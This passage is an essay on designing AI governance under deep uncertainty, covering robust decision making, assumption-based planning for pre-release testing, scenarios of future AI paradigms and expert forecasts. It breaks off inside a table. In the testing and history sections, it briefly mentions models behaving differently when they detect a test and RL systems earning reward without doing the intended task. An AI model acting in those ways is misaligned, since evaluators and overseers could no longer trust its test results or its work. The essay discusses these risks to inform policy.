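# Designing AI governance under deep uncertainty about how future AI will be built

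## What deep uncertainty is and why it applies to AI

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and public institutions through which governments try to steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Most rules for the most capable systems date from 2023 or later, and their drafters had in mind large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text in reply. Nobody can reliably predict whether the leading systems of 2035 will learn in some other way, need much less computing power, or come from companies that no regulator watches today. If they do, the current rules may fit them badly.

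Other fields have faced this problem for longer. People who plan reservoirs, sea walls and weapons programmes commit money now to projects whose value depends on conditions decades away. Over the past thirty years, some of them have adopted methods that do not depend on predicting those conditions correctly. They call this situation deep uncertainty.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which one can calculate, from uncertainty, which one cannot. A fire insurer deals in risk. It does not know which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate how many from decades of claims. A rival with the same records will set a similar premium.

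Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, described a situation further from the insurer's. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

1. how the main forces that shape the future act on one another;
2. how probable the different values of the uncertain quantities are;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

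The three authors wrote for RAND, an American policy research organisation, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses the same three-part definition. In that definition, "cannot agree" matters as much as "do not know". Even if one expert is confident in their numbers, deep uncertainty remains if the other people involved in the decision reject them.

Some writers use the term more narrowly. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, applied it to cases where the possible outcomes are known and only their probabilities are imprecise. That definition doesn't fit AI, because nobody has a complete list of the ways engineers might build a capable machine. Forecasts for the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, show the problem with incomplete lists. Most of the studies that forecast its traffic left out cheap airlines and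 price cuts by ferry companies, and twenty years after opening, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. Better probabilities would not have fixed those forecasts, because important factors were missing from them.

### One decision, two sets of odds

The standard way to choose under risk is to maximise expected value. An analyst lists the possible futures, gives each a probability, scores every policy in every future, and picks the policy with the highest probability-weighted total. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and write that, where its assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision.

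Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. It can inspect large data centres, which works well if dangerous AI continues to need them but does nothing if such AI comes to run on a few ordinary machines. Or it can protect hospitals, power grids and laboratories against attack, which does a fair amount of good in either case. These effects are assumed for illustration.

| | Dangerous AI needs large data centres | Dangerous AI runs on ordinary machines |
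|---|---|---|
| Inspect data centres | 100 | 0 |
| Harden public services | 60 | 60 |

Let *p* be the probability that dangerous AI needs large data centres. Inspection has an expected value of 100*p* and hardening has an expected value of 60 whatever *p* is, so inspection is better when *p* is above 0.6. Two ministers can both reason correctly from these values and still vote differently. One puts *p* at 0.8, scores inspection at 80, and votes for it. The other puts *p* at 0.3, scores inspection at 30, and votes for hardening.

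The ministers could average their probabilities, which gives 0.55, and hardening would win narrowly, 60 to 55. But if the cabinet counts the first minister's view twice because she has better technical advice, the average rises to about 0.63 and inspection wins. The ministers would then be disagreeing about whose opinion should weigh more instead of about AI, and the formula cannot settle that dispute either.

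People can dispute the scores too. If inspectors would miss 30 per cent of what matters, inspection earns 70 instead of 100 in the first column. Even the minister at 0.8 should then switch, because inspection's expected score falls to 56, below the alternative's 60. The probabilities can also be chosen to fit a preference. Once everyone knows that, under the original scores, inspection wins only above 0.6, a minister who wants the inspectorate for other reasons can simply say she believes 0.65. Lempert and colleagues expected the parties in long-term policy debates to pick the subjective probabilities that best support positions they already hold on ideological or financial grounds.

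### Methods that do without an agreed forecast

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for finding policies that perform acceptably across many futures rather than best in the most likely one. It grew partly out of defence research. In the early 1980s, RAND analysts were building computer simulations of combat. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptical colleagues dared them to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. Over the next decade, RAND researchers worked out that a model that cannot predict might still be useful if they ran it many times under different assumptions and saw which conclusions held. To help the US Army after the Cold War, they also developed assumption-based planning, which looks for assumptions that would make a plan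 fail if they proved false. Researchers next turned to climate change and global development. Water managers have since become the most frequent users of DMDU, according to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*. The Delta Stewardship Council (2024), a Californian state agency, reported that the state's Department of Water Resources already uses parts of the approach, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) also cites work in energy and coastal protection. These applications use robust decision making (RDM), a DMDU method that tests a policy in many simulated futures and identifies the conditions in which it fails.

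Writers on AI governance have begun to borrow from this work. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the field's handbook and an RDM study of British support for nuclear power. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats deep uncertainty as a basic condition of regulating AI, and recommends that regulators be able to act early and scale up their actions, under rules that respond quickly when conditions change. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. It is hard to predict which harms a court would consider foreseeable from a kind of system that nobody has built.

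DMDU studies take time and money, and practitioners recommend them under three conditions: the uncertainty is deep, the decision-makers have many options to combine, and the system is complicated enough to surprise experts. AI policymakers have many options, including chip export controls, reporting duties, and public research. Surprises are also likely, because AI companies respond to rules by changing what they build. Whether the uncertainty is deep depends on how developers make AI and on what informed people expect them to do next.

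### How developers build AI, and what changed after 2024

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often many billions. (The planners' simulation models are a different thing.) Training means setting those numbers. Developers of a language model start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. They can follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries actions, such as steps in a proof or edits to software, and the training procedure adjusts it toward those that earn reward. Both stages use computing power, or "compute". Inference compute is the compute a system uses when it runs, rather than during training. A paradigm is the basic way developers build and train the most capable systems.

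For several years, developers improved language models mainly by making pretraining runs bigger. Then in late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. OpenAI had used RL to train it to write out long reasoning before answering, and it did better on hard problems when it could work for longer. Other developers followed, and the leading companies have since sought a growing share of their progress from RL and inference compute. Pretraining remains the first step, so people can disagree about whether o1 started a new paradigm or extended the old one.

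The change affected AI policy. Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped conceive the US government's AI Action Plan, describes how in *How I Approach AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional. He had opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, partly because models at the time could not reflect on their work, catch mistakes and backtrack. He had promised to change his position if models gained these abilities. A few weeks with o1 convinced him that they had, and he later supported the bill's successor. SB 1047 would also have written training-compute thresholds into law, which Ball thinks were out of date before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Training compute is an incomplete measure of a system's capability once the system can do better by working longer on each problem.

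### What experts expect next

Informed people disagree about whether extending today's methods will produce systems that match humans at most intellectual work. Ball's Hyperdimensional essay describes two camps that mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence". One expects that systems will soon be able to do all human cognitive labour without supervision. The other thinks this is impossible, or doesn't take it seriously, and plans for very good language models.

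Ball thought that the language models of 2025 could not act purposefully over long periods or keep learning after release, which is called continual learning. He did not claim to know that these were the only gaps. He guessed that developers would first close both between 2029 and 2035, but said a much later date would not surprise him. He wrote that everyone would then see the models of 2025 much as Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of them, already does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a larger change, to a learning algorithm that works on the principles of the human brain.

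Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people across intellectual work, indirectly reflect the same dispute. Anyone who expects AGI within a year or two must think present methods are nearly sufficient, while a forecast of 2050 leaves time for several inventions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post that collects such forecasts, reports that Elon Musk of the AI company xAI expects AGI by the end of 2026 and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it about a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gives it about a 28 per cent chance by 2030. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom the post labels an "architecture skeptic", expects it to take about a decade.

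A standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, expects slower progress. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

Some of this spread comes from definitions. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and Musk and Hassabis may have something easier in mind. But panellists also differ widely when they answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their forecasts for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast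 was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 per cent of those problems by 2030.

Individual forecasters also revise their estimates substantially. FutureSearch recorded that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows a similar pattern across a wider group, whose forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone in that group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A legislature that tied its bill to the current forecast would have had to redraft it twice by April 2026.

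### The forecasters' objection

These forecasters all give numerical estimates, which challenges the claim that the uncertainty is deep. A government could take a panel's median, or weight forecasters by past accuracy, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. If it did not, lobbyists and legislators would still bring their own, less informed probabilities to the debate. Climate researchers have had the same argument for years. The IPCC noted that, despite the difficulty, researchers were increasingly estimating probability distributions for climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the planet warms as greenhouse gases build up.

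The objection is right for some decisions. An investor or a single company can act on its own odds, and would be foolish to ignore a good forecaster. Forecasts are less useful to a legislature. In earlier work, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Survey wording can also introduce errors. The institute revised its first report on the panel after critics found a mistake in how it had framed a question. The larger problem is that these forecasts mostly concern when AI will reach some level of ability. A regulator choosing between inspecting data centres and hardening hospitals needs to know what kind of machine will reach it, and cannot learn that from a date for AGI, however well judged.

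Anyone with an excellent forecast would still have to persuade people who start from other beliefs. Lempert and colleagues thought researchers might convince any reasonable party about climate sensitivity, but not about the chance that new technology would make emission cuts much cheaper. The next AI paradigm looks much more like the second case, because it depends on an invention and there is no long record of similar inventions from which opponents could estimate the same frequency. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separately measure the beliefs of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. A law on advanced AI needs the support, or at least the compliance, of people from most of those groups.

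Even if people agreed on a probability, they could still disagree about what it justifies. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he sometimes lets an uncertain forecast guide his personal decisions, but wants much more confidence before he recommends a policy with real downsides. Someone more worried about catastrophe could accept the same odds but put the burden of proof on those who want to wait.

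Forecasts are still useful. Lempert and colleagues introduce probabilities late, after the analysis has narrowed the important uncertainties to a few, and then ask how different the probabilities would need to be to change the conclusion. For the two ministers, the conclusion changes at a probability of 0.6. If their estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, they remain opposed. If their estimates are 0.8 and 0.65, both are above the threshold, so they could vote the same way without resolving their disagreement.

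## Stating the decision and the assumptions behind a proposal

AI policies often reach legislators as finished proposals. Khan (2026) gives an example from Washington in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. On 2 June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also had a bipartisan draft bill. A legislator who starts from such texts can spend months on their wording without asking what the law should achieve, or whether a different policy would achieve it better. Analysts who use RDM write down the whole decision before they examine any one proposal.

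### The XLRM worksheet

A worksheet called XLRM sets out the decision and the assumptions behind a proposal. X stands for external uncertainties, which affect the result but which the decision-maker can't control. L stands for levers, the things a government can require, forbid, fund or build. R stands for the relationships that connect levers and uncertainties to outcomes, and M stands for the measures of success.

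A hypothetical government has several leading AI companies on its territory and wants a policy for the next ten years. It has narrowed its options to four packages, which are the running example from here on.

| Package | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Compute rule | Sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who trains a model above it must report the model, test it before release and protect it from theft. |
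| Company rule | Places the same duties on any company that spends more than a set sum on AI research, whatever kind of system it builds. Lawyers call this entity-based regulation. |
| Preparedness programme | Places no new duties on developers. Pays for disease surveillance, for the defence of hospitals and power grids, and for a team that responds to AI incidents. The aim is societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whoever built the system. |
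| Mixed package | Combines lighter reporting and testing duties with a smaller preparedness programme and a staff who track how developers build AI. |

The completed worksheet might look like this:

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| X | Which paradigm produces the most capable systems; how much compute they need; how many organisations can build them; how much they learn after release; what other countries do |
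| L | The four packages, plus current law for comparison |
| R | How each package changes what developers build, what officials find out, and how much damage an attack or accident does |
| M | Severe harm avoided; benefits kept; cost; freedom from abuse of power |

Whether an entry belongs under X or L depends on who is deciding. A small country has to take American rules as given, while the United States can rewrite them.

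In a full RDM study, R is a computer simulation, but a rough formula also helps. Let *H* be the harm that dangerous AI would do without any new policy. A duty to test models before release avoids roughly *H* × *c* × *d* × *a*, where *c* is the share of dangerous systems that the duty covers, *d* is the chance that testers detect the danger in a covered system, and *a* is the chance that someone acts on the finding in time. With invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the duty avoids about half the harm. If a new paradigm lets many small groups build dangerous systems and *c* falls to 0.2, the duty avoids about 11 per cent, even with equally good testers, while a power grid's defences are unaffected because they don't depend on *c*.

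The entries under M need definitions that officials could apply. The definition of severe harm could borrow from SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the bill's definition of "critical harm" included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. "Benefits kept" covers new medicines, cheaper services and the chance for small firms to compete. Cost means public spending plus what companies spend to comply.

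Abuse of power is harder to measure, but we can ask how a dishonest official or executive could misuse each package. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to record their customers' identities, payment methods and internet addresses. Investigators could use these records to find an illegal training run, but a dishonest official could also use them to monitor a company they held a grudge against.

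### Common mistakes in framing

Counting only one outcome, as governments are tempted to do, can make extreme policies look best. If severe harm avoided were the only entry under M, shutting down AI research would score highest, and giving police the power to search any building for computers would raise the score further. A single measure also ignores people who want something else from the law. Of the five American proposals that Narayanan and colleagues compared, the one from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups concentrated on consumer protection, civil rights and competition. Its supporters would have no reason to trust an analysis that gave those outcomes no weight.

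RAND's 2003 book on long-term policy recommends judging each strategy by several value systems and leaving the moral and political trade-offs until people can see the specific alternatives. A minister can more easily say whether finding illegal training runs justifies access to customer records than how much liberty she would give up for safety in general.

Some trade-offs may also be weaker than people suppose. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce risk with little effect on innovation, contrary to the common belief that making AI development safer must slow it down. Whether they are right is a question about R, which an analyst can investigate only by measuring harm and benefits on separate scales.

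Choosing levers before goals narrows the options. A ministry that has already decided to regulate compute will ask where to set the threshold and consider only compute rules. The simplest remedy is to fill in the goals (M) first, then look for at least one lever that no ministry or lobbyist has suggested.

Proposals also leave out some of what they require, especially people's time. Narayanan and colleagues point out that several proposals rely on the same outside auditors and experts, so a government that adopted more than one could overburden them. Officials with technical skills are scarce too, and while they review test reports they can't protect hospital networks. The preparedness programme has no compliance costs for developers, but it would compete for the same people.

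### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning examines a single proposal more closely than the worksheet, which sets out the whole decision. It works on plans that are already written, so a legislator can apply it to a bill. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. Planners list these assertions and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly if each one were false, and whether a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. They need only agree that the event is plausible, so they can list it even if they disagree about its probability.

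Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests on it, and "vulnerable" if future events could overturn it. In his example, someone planning a first date at a restaurant worries about the weather and the traffic but never thinks to ask whether the guest eats seafood. Organisations also overlook assumptions. In 1987, Dewar's team found that a proposed American military doctrine rested on an unwritten assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The doctrine was revised to address this assumption explicitly, although the lead turned out to last.

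Such cases show that the method finds hidden assumptions. They are weaker evidence that it improves results because, as Dewar admits, it is hard to count surprises that never happened.

### What must be true for pre-release testing to work

Suppose a bill bans the release of any advanced AI model until an approved tester has checked whether it could help people make weapons or attack computer networks. Four US senators proposed a similar scheme in 2024, in which licences depended on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the law is meant to last ten years, an analyst might sort its assumptions as follows.

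| Assumption | Would the law fail without it? | Could it plausibly fail within ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays as it was when testers examined it | Yes | Yes |
| Officials know who developed the model | Yes | Yes |
| Tests reveal what the model can do | Yes | Yes |
| Time passes between training and use | Yes | Yes |
| Courts will enforce the ban | Yes | Unlikely |
| Testers can keep using today's test questions | No, they can write new ones | Yes |

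The first four need the most attention.

Testing requirements assume a fixed model, because testers examine and report on one particular set of weights. Developers already update models after release, and a law can deal with occasional updates by requiring a new test after each significant change. Continual learning would be much harder to handle. If a system adjusts itself every hour from its users' work, the version that passed in January may have little in common with the one in use by June, and two customers may have different versions on the same day. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by 24 researchers and one of the five proposals in the CSET study, partly addresses this by calling for developers to repeat their risk assessments and, if necessary, roll a model back. These measures would help only if someone noticed the change and the developer could still withdraw the altered copies.

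A bill that requires developers to test their models assumes that the regulator can identify them. That is easy while a few large companies make the advanced models. If a small group could train a dangerous system on ordinary machines and publish it anonymously, officials would learn of it when everyone else did. Even when the companies are known, it can be unclear which one is responsible. One firm may do the pretraining, another the reinforcement learning, and a third may connect the model to tools that let it send payments or run laboratory equipment. The bill would have to say which of them must arrange the test.

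**Tests that reveal what the model can do.** A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do it. The testers may have prompted it poorly or stopped too soon. If testers give a reasoning model an hour on a problem and a criminal later gives it a week, the test result will understate the danger. A model might also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability a system may have.

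The bill depends on a gap between the end of a model's training and its first use. But a company can let its own staff use a new model the day training ends, and may never release it. With continual learning, training does not end. In either case, release no longer marks when the danger begins. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", where a rule becomes useless or harmful because one of its terms no longer stands in for the real concern. SB 1047 was broader. It would have barred developers from *using* a model, as well as providing access to it, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even so, a developer would have needed some way to judge that risk before the first use.

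These assumptions can fail together. If a model learns continually, it keeps changing and there is no gap between training and use, so an analyst who treated the two assumptions as independent would underestimate the chance that both fail.

### Assumptions that many proposals share

Narayanan and colleagues examined the assumptions behind five proposals from OpenAI, civil society groups, researchers, the Californian legislature and the US Senate. Four of the five relied on outside auditors having the capacity and access to examine AI systems. The CSET team cites research that found that auditors often lack independence and that audit standards are poorly defined. Four also relied on finding and tracking the risks of advanced AI before they cause harm. Only SB 1047 relied on developers being able to shut a model down completely, which they could not do once other people had copies.

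An assumption is no safer because several proposals share it. If four laws depend on competent auditors and there are none, all four will fail. All five proposals also first appeared in 2023 or early 2024, before o1, and were written with similar technology in mind. The CSET team's lists of shared assumptions leave out the idea that a model stays the same after release. An analyst who looked only for stated or shared assumptions could miss it, as the host in Dewar's example forgot to ask about seafood.

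Few authors list their assumptions. Winter and Bullock list five, the first of which is that there is a real possibility that someone will invent transformative AI within about ten years. A reader who rejects that claim knows which part of their argument to dispute.

### Assumptions that a rule creates

A plan can also create new weaknesses. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a new way. The company's survival then depends on new equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable, neither of which mattered to the original problem.

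AI rules can change how developers build AI. Suppose testing and the resulting delay cost a company $20 million per model, while switching to a method the law does not cover costs an extra $15 million. The company saves $5 million by switching, and its system escapes testing. If testing and delay had cost $10 million, the company would have kept the original method. A more demanding test can therefore reduce the number of systems tested. An analysis that lists the next paradigm only under X, as a factor outside the government's control, will miss this effect because the government's own rule helps determine that paradigm. This influence may be welcome if the alternative is easier to understand and control, but officials should know that they are exerting it.

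### Preparing for an assumption to fail

Once planners have found the weak assumptions, they can try to keep them true, which Dewar calls shaping, or prepare for them to fail, which he calls hedging. In his example, someone has to drive an unreliable car to a dinner. Taking the car to a mechanic beforehand is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. The CSET team mostly recommends shaping. All five of its proposals need companies, users and government to share information, so it suggests that policymakers fund ways to share it, whichever proposal they later adopt. For pre-release testing, a government could also fund research into better tests and train independent auditors.

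Hedging is harder, because planners have to treat a possible failure as if it had already happened. For example, officials would have to suppose that an unknown group had published a dangerous, untested model, and ask what they would wish they had done ten years earlier. They might wish they had set up an incident team or prepared hospitals to keep working through a cyberattack. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and working out the response there, because a realistic setting makes other people more willing to take part.

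## Building scenarios of how advanced AI might be made

A scenario is an invented world, used by planners to test policies, in which advanced AI is made in a particular way. A government needs several scenarios, because a policy that still works when one assumption proves wrong may fail when a different one does. Each scenario has to be plausible, though nobody has to believe it will come true. The set has to be varied enough that every policy being compared faces conditions that could make it fail.

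### Why technical labels make poor scenarios

Most published lists of possible AI futures sort them by technology. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024), in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, describe three routes: bigger language models, combinations of separate abilities such as planning and memory, and new underlying technology such as quantum computers. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists four routes from AGI to systems far beyond it: larger models, new paradigms, better coordination among many AI agents, and AI that improves itself.

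Such lists help researchers decide what to work on, but they are less useful to someone drafting a law. Maykish and colleagues mention "liquid neural networks", which need less computing power than standard designs and keep adjusting themselves as new data arrive. A regulator needs to know these two properties, not the name, because any design that has them might fall below a compute threshold and might change after testers have examined it.

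Labels for advanced AI also multiply and go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms. It also describes American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "high-performance computers" and at first defined them as machines capable of 195 million operations a second. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

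### Six features that decide whether a rule works

The rough formula for pre-release testing, *H* × *c* × *d* × *a*, suggests a better way to choose which features of AI design to include in the scenarios. A feature belongs if changing it would change the harm (*H*), the duty's coverage (*c*), the chance of detection (*d*), the chance of timely action (*a*) or how well another governance lever works. Six features meet this criterion.

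The computing power a system needs and the number of actors able to build it both affect *c*. If a dangerous system needs 50,000 specialised chips, the companies that sell chips and electricity will know roughly who could be building one, but they won't if it needs only eight. More actors can usually build a system that needs less computing power, but if only one company knows the method, only that company can build it until the secret leaks.

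Warning time is the interval between when outsiders could first notice a sign of a dangerous ability and when someone could first use that ability to do serious harm. It limits *a*. An agency that takes nine months to issue an order can't act on three months' warning.

Whether a system keeps learning after release affects *d*, because a test report describes the system as it was on the day of the test. How much of the system's reasoning outsiders can inspect also affects *d*. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that the steps a reasoning model writes out could help people check it for deception or bias, if researchers can make those steps more faithful to what the model computes. Testers could not use this method on a system that reasoned only in long strings of numbers.

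A system's goals are the outcomes it acts to bring about, and what testers should look for depends on where those goals come from. If programmers wrote the goals down, testers could read them, but if the goals emerged from training, testers would have to infer them from the system's behaviour and would want to know which behaviour the training had rewarded.

### The four scenarios

If each of the six features could take two values, there would be 64 scenarios. An analyst can discard most of them because the features are correlated. The computing power needed to build a system largely determines how many groups can build one and how much warning outsiders get. The way a system learns largely determines whether it keeps learning, where its goals come from, and how easily people can read its reasoning.

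The running example includes three kinds of AI that learn in different ways. Scaled language models learn mainly from text, RL-heavy agents learn mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), and brain-like AI uses the kind of learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects. Nobody knows how much computing power brain-like AI would need, so the example includes two versions of it that need different amounts.

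| Feature | Scaled language models | RL-heavy agents | Low-compute brain-like AI | High-compute brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed | Very large data centres | Very large data centres, used more for RL and inference | A few ordinary machines | Very large data centres |
| Actors able to build it | A handful of companies | A handful of companies | Hundreds of small groups | A handful of companies and states |
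| Warning time | Months to a year | Months, with sudden jumps on tasks that are easy to score | Weeks, or none | Months |
| Learning after release | Occasional updates | Some, on users' tasks | Continual | Continual |
| Source of goals | Human text, then people's ratings and written principles | Mostly rewards for completing tasks | Built-in drives, shaped by experience | Built-in drives, shaped by experience |
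| Inspectable reasoning | Partly, in ordinary language | Less, if the written steps become harder to read | Very little | Very little |

The entries are assumptions, and a government could change any of them. Existing systems fall between the first two columns, because companies already apply a good deal of RL to their language models. The two brain-like columns differ only in the top three rows, so if a policy works in one and fails in the other, the cause must be computing power or something that follows from it.

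The table leaves out language models and RL agents that need little computing power. The most capable systems of both kinds have so far needed a lot, and the low-compute brain-like scenario already shows how well policies work when a dangerous system needs little. But Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one future in which small AI systems dominate and another in which ever-larger models remain important. A government worried about small systems could add a fifth scenario, with low-compute language models that stay fixed after release and reason in readable text. These models would be easier to test than brain-like AI, but finding all of them would be just as hard.

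Genewein's route through better-coordinated agents is harder to place. If a thousand agents could do together what none could do alone, testing one agent would not reveal the danger, and none of the six features records this. An analyst could treat this route as a variant of the RL-heavy scenario, with the same machines but a lower value of *d*.

By contrast, a new technical proposal often needs no new column. The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants to build AI around world models, which learn how things behave by observing them and can then predict the results of an action. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using one such model moved objects it had never seen before. If the mature version of LeCun's AI needs large data centres and keeps learning from experience, regulators will face much the same problems as with high-compute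 brain-like AI. If it stays fixed after release, it will be easier to test.

### What people used to expect

AI researchers and journalists have been predicting how intelligent machines would be designed since the 1950s, with mixed results. Transformer recalls that the *New York Times* greeted the perceptron, an early brain-inspired learning program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write rules by hand. In one project, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Then learning networks came back, and every large language model is built from distant descendants of the perceptron. Someone who planned in 1975 for the dominant approach would have picked the wrong one, while someone who believed the *Times* would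 have expected results too soon.

Some of the most impressive AI systems of the 2010s learned by trial and error. In 2015 DeepMind described a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. Two years later, its AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games. It was natural to suppose that more general AI would also learn from scratch by earning reward, and safety researchers often wrote with such a machine in mind. The running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was a cleaning robot that might disable its vision if it were rewarded for seeing no mess.

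The first widely useful general systems learned from text instead. This training gave them a great deal of knowledge about the human world, which a robot trained from scratch would have had to discover. But developers brought RL back as a later stage of training, and this brought back problems that the 2016 paper described, such as systems that earn reward without doing the intended task. A regulator who had dismissed that work in 2021 as a failed forecast would have needed it by 2025.

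Yann LeCun was better than most at predicting how AI would be built. In a 2016 lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabeled data was most of the cake and reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. This fairly describes how developers built language models for several years afterwards. He now expects language models to be a dead end, and his record gives some support to the view that the paradigm will change again.

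Expectations about AI's motivation also changed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the decade's best-known book on the dangers of AI, discussed what would happen if programmers gave a powerful machine a badly chosen final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom doubted that anyone could express human happiness in computer code. Developers of language models didn't have to, because the models absorb descriptions of what people value from text and are then trained on people's ratings of their replies. Some developers also train them to follow a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. Models can therefore describe human values well, but they may not act on them under pressure, so part of Bostrom's worry remains.

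*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, instead described how advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, with no single agent pursuing its own long-term aims. He was partly right, since companies do sell AI as a service that answers requests. But one model now handles translation, programming and chemistry, where his picture would have suggested a separate system for each. Companies have also turned these models into agents that work through long tasks with little supervision.

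Some forecasts were more accurate. Kokotajlo and Lifland report in *AI 2027* that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted the rise of chatbots, step-by-step written reasoning, greater use of inference compute, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. The list is impressive, but Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the entries themselves and don't list the misses beside them.

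The arrival date of AGI has been no easier to predict than its design. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, recall that a decade ago few people believed AGI would emerge in their lifetime. In 2024 Musk erred in the other direction when he predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He has since moved his prediction for AGI to the end of 2026. Maykish and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2025.

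These cases are a poor sample for calculating an error rate, because people remember striking forecasts and most of these forecasts came without probabilities. Bostrom and the 2016 safety researchers were also mainly exploring what could go wrong rather than predicting what companies would build. A government therefore can't use this record to estimate how likely the present paradigm is to last. The record does show informed people extrapolating from the best system of their day and missing what came next, often within five years. Abandoned approaches have also returned, so a government should be slow to drop a scenario because it has gone out of fashion.

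### How soon might the paradigm change?

In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimated in May 2026 how long the next big change might take. He was replying to people who argue that language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be too far away to worry about. Alexander was willing to grant that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he disputed that this makes it so distant.

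His method relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has already lasted *a* years can be expected to last about *a* years more. A short derivation shows what the rule assumes. Suppose the gap between two comparable advances lasts *T* years, and we are looking at it from a random moment within the gap. The fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. More than *t* further years remain only if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). So the chance that no comparable advance comes within *t* years is:

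*a*/(*a* + *t*)

The chance of an advance reaches 25 per cent when this expression equals 0.75, which happens when *t* is a third of *a*. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. That was nine years before Alexander wrote, so he gave a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dated modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to 2010, sixteen years before he wrote. That gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as deep learning within a little over five years. The chance reaches 50 per cent after nine years for an advance like the transformer and after sixteen for one like deep learning.

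Everything depends on which past advance one treats as comparable. The table applies the formula to other milestones on Alexander's own list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance of another within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 83% |
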